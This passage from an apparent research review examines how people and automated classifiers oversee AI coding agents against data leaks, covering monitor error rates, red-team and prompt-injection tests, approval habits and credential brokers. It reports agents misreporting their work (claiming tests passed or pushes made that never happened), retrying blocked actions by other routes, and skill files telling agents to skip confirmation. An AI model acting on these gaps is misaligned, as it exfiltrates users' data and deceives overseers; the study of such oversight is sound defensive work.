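After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first half. They went beyond the required check about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Reviewers of data transfers rarely get such feedback.

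Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. They also took longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of this extra time must have gone into making the fix, so the difference doesn't show how spending longer on a review affects its success. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

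A silent defect in code passes the available checks. An improper data transfer can also pass them if it goes to an approved recipient and a secret scanner does not flag it. Asking an agent whether it has leaked anything is as vague as a request to "check the code". A more specific check would be to find out what the agent sent after it opened the payroll folder.

The comparison has limits. A programmer can rerun faulty code until the defect shows, but rerunning an agent may not reproduce a leak, so the reviewer needs a record of what happened. The programmers also had written requirements, whereas nobody may have written down which data was confidential. The exercises were short, and a third of the tasks had silent defects, a much higher rate than a reviewer should expect for leaks.

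### Do experts notice more?

In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger one. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Li and colleagues, however, found that participants with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants under every type of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the one-time notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. In one scenario, an agent recommended a malicious software package whose name imitated that of a genuine one. None of the technical experts noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others.

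The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the evidence that expertise made people perform worse is weak, because the gaps are small enough to be chance even when the three groups are combined. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise did not protect people.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain the apparent conflict. A silent defect is a mistake in the code, which programming skill helps to find. The attacks changed how the agent worked, often while its output still looked competent. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the output and trusted the process without checking it. If so, an experienced developer who is very good at spotting bugs in an agent's pull request could be no better than anyone else at noticing that the agent had emailed a customer list to a stranger.

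Participants' confidence in their own ability did not predict how many attacks they noticed. Before the tasks, 75% of Li and colleagues' participants felt confident that they could identify problems with AI output. Those with high confidence noticed 8.0% of attacks, and those with low confidence noticed 8.9%. Participants who rated the agent's output as inconsistent with their expectations noticed far more attacks, at 24.3% compared with 6.9%. However, they gave this rating after the task, so noticing a problem may have caused it.

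### Displays that raise confidence

A better display of the agent's work ought to help if reviewers lack the right evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to carry out tasks. Its trace lists each step in words, with summaries and screenshots. The agent writes many of these descriptions, so the trace is partly a self-report.

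They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

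The second study compared three kinds of summary of completed runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text explaining the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process. The tasks differed between summaries, so the differences in accuracy may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The specification took the longest to use.

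For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each item to the relevant screenshot and part of the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
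|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, while two people had done so with the original display. The published averages imply that participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

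Participants also became more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. The increase is large by the usual conventions, but it is based on 11 decisions with each display, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The interval for accuracy is also wide, so a larger study might still find that the interface improves or reduces accuracy.

The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand to imitate a system that summarises what the agent reports, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A tick beside "no customer data shared" would have the same weakness if the software took it from the agent's summary.

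### Something specific to look for

These studies raise the question of whether people catch more when they have a specific thing to look for and evidence they can easily check it against. Earlier research on code written by people supports part of this idea. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change with two security flaws. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, which is itself a way for data to leak. The other was an unsafe encryption method.

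Some participants were asked simply to review the code, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security problems. Mentioning security made participants about eight times as likely to detect the flaws. If this figure compares probabilities, at most about one in eight participants would have detected the flaws without the prompt, but it may compare odds, in which case the starting rate could have been higher.

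Two more groups received the same instruction with a checklist. One list came from OWASP's general guide to code review, and the researchers tailored the other to the change and its actual flaws. Neither list led to a statistically significant improvement in detection over the instruction alone. This suggests that naming the problem is not enough, although it does not rule out a modest benefit.

An earlier experiment also suggests that some people need more than a warning. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 participants review code that failed to check its input. Participants found the flaw more easily when the code contained a well-known pattern of attack. The researchers then warned everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, but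 60 participants still did not. No group looked again without a warning, so the second look itself may explain some of the improvement.

The results give moderate support for changing what reviewers look for, and weaker support for using a list to do it. Giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly seems to matter at least as much, and that evidence probably has to come from somewhere other than the agent's account. Participants in the Python study who tested a relevant requirement themselves got their result from running the code, and they usually understood it, whereas the green ticks repeated the agent's claims. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the organised approval prompts that did better than a short description contained correct facts about each action. No experiment has separately varied what reviewers look for, how much effort checking takes and where the evidence comes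 from.

In the mail scenario, the software could use the mail server's records to list every message sent during the run, including any the agent later deleted. The user would then only have to check whether they had asked the agent to write to each recipient. The reply to the attacker would appear as an extra line with an unfamiliar address. Nobody has tested such a list, and it would work less well for an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day. The user would also miss the leak in the invoice example, because the auditor was supposed to receive an email and only the attachment was wrong.

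## Tests of automated checks that take over part of the review

Anthropic gives an example of what the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can stop. An agent at the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the command and asked the user how to proceed, so nobody had to spot the attempt in a log. Auto mode is now the default for new interactive terminal sessions on every plan, so many developers already rely on it.

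### How auto mode handles a tool call

Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order of decisions:

1. The software compares the call with the user's "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. A match usually settles the matter, but auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside that folder, the software asks the user.
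3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier judges the call from the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task.

The attempt to publish the report would have reached the classifier unless the user had written a rule about code-sharing sites. The decision depends on the destination, as it does for a push to a public or private repository, and the classifier treats a code-sharing site as external until the user names it as trusted.

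The classifier cannot override a "deny" rule, but these rules have no way to check what a file contains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares written security instructions for Claude Code with its built-in controls, gives "never commit secrets" as an example of an instruction that no permission pattern can check. The built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the instructions by an automated count, but human labels suggest that the true share is lower.

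The classifier's own rules are written in ordinary sentences, and many of them do not apply if the user has asked for exactly that action. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The block is not absolute, because a model still decides whether a command counts as exfiltration, and the agent may send data to any service that the user has listed as trusted.

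After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody is usually there to answer. In March 2026 the software ended such a run at the limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation it now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. An agent left running overnight could therefore try one route after another before anyone looked at the blocks.

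### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic first published error rates for the classifier in March 2026, when the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gave a yes or no for each action. If the filter flagged an action, the model went over the same material again and reasoned before deciding.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
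| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, among 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses. In 1,000 harmless calls, it would reduce false alarms from 85 to four. Most false alarms only force the agent to retry, because it usually finds another way. A company worried mainly about exfiltration might still prefer the fast filter, at least for agents that handle customer records.

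The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The cases are all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on unnoticed overreach.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Human reviewers can also easily skip checking whether the user authorised an action. The classifier missed real overreach about three times as often as synthetic exfiltration, even though many of the synthetic attempts were disguised. An agent that goes too far while trying to help may be harder to catch than one that is plainly sending data to a stranger.

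These figures come from an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has since added rules about where data may go.

### Three tests from the summer of 2026

Anthropic published three more results in August 2026. It ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment with human testers, and it commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to try prompt injections. It also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which gives its own account in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

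| Test | Who paid | Test material | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to human testers | Anthropic | One "clearly dangerous" command for each of 1,053 testers | 89% blocked | Not published |
| Apollo Research | Neither company says | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% missed before changes to the classifier, 7% after | Not published |
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | 72 injection scenarios, ten attempts at each | No success in 720 attempts | Not published |

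The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Of the 116 it missed, testers refused only six, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers answered every prompt, though, and a person who saw only a few selected ones might do better.

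A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so the 89% should be reported with a false-alarm rate from the same sessions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March comes from an earlier version and different material. The test commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a transfer that looks ordinary, such as the invoice file sent to an approved auditor.

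Apollo Research's pilot lasted two weeks and covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository's visibility, the state of the files and the rules for handling data. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

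The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 6% + 2% × 88%, or nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks, though it may have brought more false alarms. Anthropic published no separate result for exfiltration. It also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for everyday use, because the attacks were built to find weaknesses.

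Apollo Research also sells a product for overseeing agents and is looking for other companies that want their monitors tested, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of work. Its account leaves some of the hardest questions open, including what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days, and whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the change runs.

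We can learn little about auto mode from the Trajectory Labs result, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves and left the classifier almost nothing to stop. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

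In the same test, a competitor's product provided better evidence for automated review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time when its automated reviewer was on. Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out.

Ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten independent tests. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one observation, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. Willison (2026) later reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works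 80% of the time.

### A monitor that follows the data

Auto mode's classifier usually receives no tool results, so it is poorly suited to determining where a file came from. The lineage monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records this. They tested it on 24 pairs of scenarios that they had not used to develop it. Each pair consisted of an attack and a harmless counterpart. From these they scripted 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's restriction and 120 matching harmless points.

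The monitor raised an alert at 107 of the 120 violations, or 89.2%. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six, so software that also blocked unknown cases would have stopped 113. At the harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones, which people also find harder to detect.

In a separate experiment, two small language models carried out the tasks as agents. Without a monitor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took an unauthorised action in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack (43.3%). When the software blocked alerts and unknown cases, this fell to six (5.0%). For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. With this blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless runs.

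Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to find out which ones mattered. Removing the links between files lowered its recall on cumulative violations from 86% to 60%. When the monitor didn't have the user's original restriction to compare against, recall fell to 38% and false alarms tripled. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user has ruled out.

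The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers withheld part of the record, recall on cumulative violations fell to 64%. Because the software blocked unknown cases, the agent also completed only 77% of harmless runs. Many commercial tools do not report everything they do, so a company's results might be closer to these than to the main ones. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor reduced recall to 75%.

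Violations made up half of the test points. If only one action in 100 were a violation, the monitor's precision would fall from 95.5% to about 18% at the same error rates. But the monitor is fast and predictable. A check takes a median of 24 milliseconds and needs no extra call to a language model.

### Giving the reviewer less to check

If an agent's commands run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access, they cannot send anything out, so nobody has to judge whether they might. Anthropic gives sandboxed commands no network access by default. For a command that needs access, the agent has to list the hosts, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the software opens those hosts for that command alone. The software then checks each connection against the list, which helps with scripts that assemble an address as they run.

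A list of allowed hosts is a fairly crude filter, however. The developer's agent needs access to GitHub to reach her team's private repository, but the same access makes it possible to push to public repositories, so something still has to check which repository a push is going to.

Narrow credentials limit the damage when a secret leaks. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Anyone who copies such a key can use it from any machine until it expires or is revoked. Only 8.5% of the servers used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

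Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, stored in secure hardware that the key cannot leave. A person signs a mandate stating which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when. For a high-risk action, the person receives a summary on their own device and approves only that action. The software around the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a manipulated model cannot pass off an attacker's server as GitHub. The design has not been implemented, and Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse whatever the mandate permits.

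A broker is a simpler arrangement that companies already sell. It stores the key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests without ever showing it to the agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. They work for Corvic AI, the company that makes it.

They ran code in the environment an agent would use and made 16 checks, fixing the expected result of each beforehand. The code called GitHub and received an authenticated reply, although it held no key. They found no key in the environment's variables or in 12 common locations for credentials. They also called three services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. An unrelated service rejected a call because it was not authenticated. The GitHub reply shows that the environment had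 a network connection, so a missing connection does not explain why no key leaked.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. A separate connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but a frustrated user might respond by pasting the key into the chat. Kenney and colleagues describe their test as small and hand-picked, and it did not cover redirected requests or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over.

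They also used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too much access only fell from 20 to 15. For example, a broker would protect the developer's database password, but if that password gives access to every customer record, the agent could still fetch the records through the broker and send them elsewhere.

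### The decisions that return to the person

An organisation has to tell the software what counts as internal, and Anthropic recommends that most do so with a plain-language list of the repositories, domains and storage they trust. Each entry removes an obstacle to every later transfer to that destination, so a careless entry can do more damage than carelessly approving a single prompt. Claude Code can draft the list from the project's files and recent commands. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards, so approving it has larger consequences than most approvals.

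Whoever writes the rules can also weaken them by accident. Replacing the built-in list of absolute prohibitions, instead of adding to it, deletes the rule against exfiltration. Developers can write personal exceptions that override some of their organisation's rules, but not the absolute ones or a centrally set "deny" rule. A reviewer can print the rules in effect with the command "claude auto-mode config", and it would be sensible to do so after every change.

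People also have to judge blocked actions, and many of these will be false alarms, as with a secret scanner's alerts. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of which are attempts to send data out. At the March error rates for exfiltration and harmless calls, the classifier would block about 49 calls, only nine of them real attempts. The agent would work around many of the blocks without help, but the person reviewing the rest would still see mostly harmless requests.

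In most sessions, a block notice gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The reviewer can open the full command from the list of denied actions and should do so before allowing a retry. Anthropic says repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and suggests adding the destination to the trusted list. That is reasonable for a company's own package server, but an agent following hidden instructions could also try the same destination repeatedly, so the reviewer needs to know who runs the server before trusting it.

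Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Kenney and colleagues would also require approval for transfers, publication outside the organisation and bulk exports, even with a broker in place.

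## Records of review in everyday use

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because of how people used the earlier setup, in which Claude Code stopped and asked for approval. The company's usage records cover people working on their own projects, where no researcher had planted dangerous commands, so the records show what users clicked but not which clicks were mistakes.

### Approvals, refusals and missing prompts

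In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that turns prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. (The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.) For example, a developer who allows every Python command so that her tests run without interruption also allows a Python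 script to upload her credentials file without a prompt.

According to The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small.

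An approval prompt can also disappear without the user deciding anything. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills, the instruction packages that agents load for particular tasks. About one in 17 contained a line that loosened oversight, for example by telling the agent to push without confirmation or to add an option that answers "yes" to every question. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally. The one-in-17 figure is rough because the detector used to produce it found 61% of such lines in a test, and only about 70% of the lines it flagged did loosen oversight. A line in a skill can remove a check that exists only because someone instructed the agent to ask, but it cannot switch off a prompt that the software around the agent enforces.

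### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively, but accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer should approve nearly all of those. Obviously hazardous commands seem to be rare. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) report that only 0.3% of 355,942 tool calls in real coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. Many irreversible commands are legitimate, however, and the pattern did not cover data exfiltration.

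A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer reads the requests. Suppose two reviewers each answer 1,000 requests, ten of which are unsafe. One reads everything and refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless requests out of caution. The other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second will on average stop fewer than one unsafe request. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe. Anthropic knew this in its experiment with paid testers, so the experiment's 13.6% refusal rate is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

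The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that people saw. When a user writes a rule to allow routine commands, those commands are no longer counted, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve refusal. Users who tire of prompts and switch them off are not counted either, which may leave the more patient users. Nobody has published enough detail to work out the net effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent asked for fewer unwise things, or that the mix of prompts changed.

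The same users rejected 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse. But people have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different design or wanting a step added, whereas a request to list the files in a folder has one sensible answer. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore only suggestive.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval by the harm that followed. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10.

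At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

This comparison does not establish that auto mode caused the lower rate, because users chose their own mode. Those who approved actions by hand may have done so because they were working on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. Anthropic does not report adjusting for task type, session length or the user's level of experience.

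The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the real flagging rates are not public. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published rates, about six per 10,000 manual sessions and about seven per 10,000 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the ranking.

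Standing rules also complicate the comparison. A rule that allows every Python command stays in force under manual approval but not in auto mode, so some of the harm in the manual group may have come from commands that nobody saw. That harm would still count against manual approval as people use it, but it would be little evidence of how well they decide when prompted.

The grader's errors could also have made auto mode look better. If the grader wrongly concluded that the user had consented to a harmful action, as the classifier often did in the cases it missed in March, it would record the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how the model's grades compare with human grades, or give a separate figure for data exfiltration.

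### How developers describe their reviewing

Researchers can use surveys to ask about attention, which usage records don't capture, but the answers depend on people's honesty and memory. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They received 583 submissions and excluded 251 because the respondents finished too quickly.

Of the 203, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. A leak involves both obtaining sensitive data and sending it out. A developer who closely reviews reads of sensitive files but not outside access can stop an agent from opening the credentials file by name. She is not protected against an agent that gets the password another way, such as from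 an error message, and then sends it out.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve actions without close review when those actions involved reading secrets, accessing personal or customer data, changing production settings, or running destructive commands. The survey cannot show whether inspecting diffs makes people more careful or whether people who are already careful are more likely to do it.

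Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy use may explain part of this difference, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, although 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets.

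Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests all looked similar.

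Their respondents used sensible rules of thumb to decide what to check. Three-quarters looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. These rules suit an agent that might break something, but they work badly for exfiltration, because an agent can read a confidential file and send it out without changing anything on the machine.

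Most respondents also set firm limits. For example, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. But Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow, so such statements may reflect people's intentions more than their actual behavior.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or running late. If a system learns permissions from past decisions, a developer who approves 40 uploads without reading them would be training it to approve the next one.

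One interviewee denied several of an agent's requests during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and kept working. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need to be able to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that depends on a password, as well as a single command that reads the password file.

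### Plans, tests and a quick look

Most developers in these studies also check the work afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they do this. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews were in July and August 2025, when agents typically did smaller tasks than they do now.

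The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they relied on shortcuts to review its work afterwards. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output or summary for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them, and one developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

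The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for finding bugs, because if the final program works, it often doesn't matter how the agent got there. One developer, who looked only at the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." But a data leak usually happens during those intermediate steps. An agent can send a customer file to an outside server while writing a correct program that passes every test, and nothing in the program would reveal it.

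### What the agent's summary leaves out

The easiest check is to read the message the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these messages cover, using a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions recorded while developers worked in their own repositories. Developers used Claude Code in 83% of the sessions. In 5,115 sessions, the researchers could compare the agent's final message with a log.

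For each session, they split the report into separate claims, such as "updated the login page" or "all tests pass", and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure of omission is the share of actions left over:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim) / (all actions in the log)

A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report had four claims. If each claim matched a different action, omission (the share of actions the report left out) would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The average over all sessions was 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven on average.

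The figure depends partly on how omissions are counted. Each claim can match only one action, so if "updated all the settings files" truthfully describes 12 edits, 11 of them count as omitted. A good summary should also leave out most of the file reads and searches. The researchers acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

A second measure avoids the one-to-one matching. A language model was given only the report and asked to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. The number of each kind was then compared with the log. The score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.20 out of 1. A person who knows how developers work might do better, because the model was told not to fill gaps with plausible actions.

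The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed a validation check. Simple rules settled about 45% of the claims, for example by finding a named file in the log. A language model judged most of the others by deciding whether the log supported them. The researchers coded 99 of the model-judged claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on only 55.

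Some agreement would occur by chance. The model accepted 67% of the 99 claims and the hand coding accepted 36%, so two judges who accepted claims at those rates without regard to their content would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Most of the errors also went the same way. The model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected only seven that the hand coding accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They argue that the omission figure still holds, because a lenient judge matches too many claims to actions, which makes reports look more complete than they are.

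The failure shows a risk in having one model check another's summary against the log. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an older, small model, and a stronger one might do better, but someone would have to test it by hand first.

In one rejected claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to the server, but its log contained no push. Falsely reporting a push doesn't leak data, but it shows that a summary can be wrong about the kind of action a reviewer needs to know about.

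A reviewer who reads only the summary therefore cannot conclude that no data was sent out just because the summary mentions no transfer. The share of leaks that go unmentioned is not necessarily ten in eleven, because agents presumably choose what to report, and an email that the user asked for is more likely to appear than a web request made in passing. But unplanned transfers, like that web request, are the ones that matter here. Explicit statements of what the agent did not do are also uncommon, at about one claim in 20, and "I sent nothing outside the company" would need checking against the log like any other claim.

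A report with omissions is not a useful warning sign, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Comparing the summary with the plan is little help either, although Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied on plans. In sessions with a stated plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of its steps. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Part of that pattern results from how the measures work, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. Even so, a reviewer who checks a summary against an approved plan is comparing two texts the agent wrote, and neither is a record of what happened.

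### Twice as many changes

Reviewers also have more to check than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

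The company reached that level in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that adopting and using the tools multiplied pull requests by about 1.46. They caution that developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

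| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

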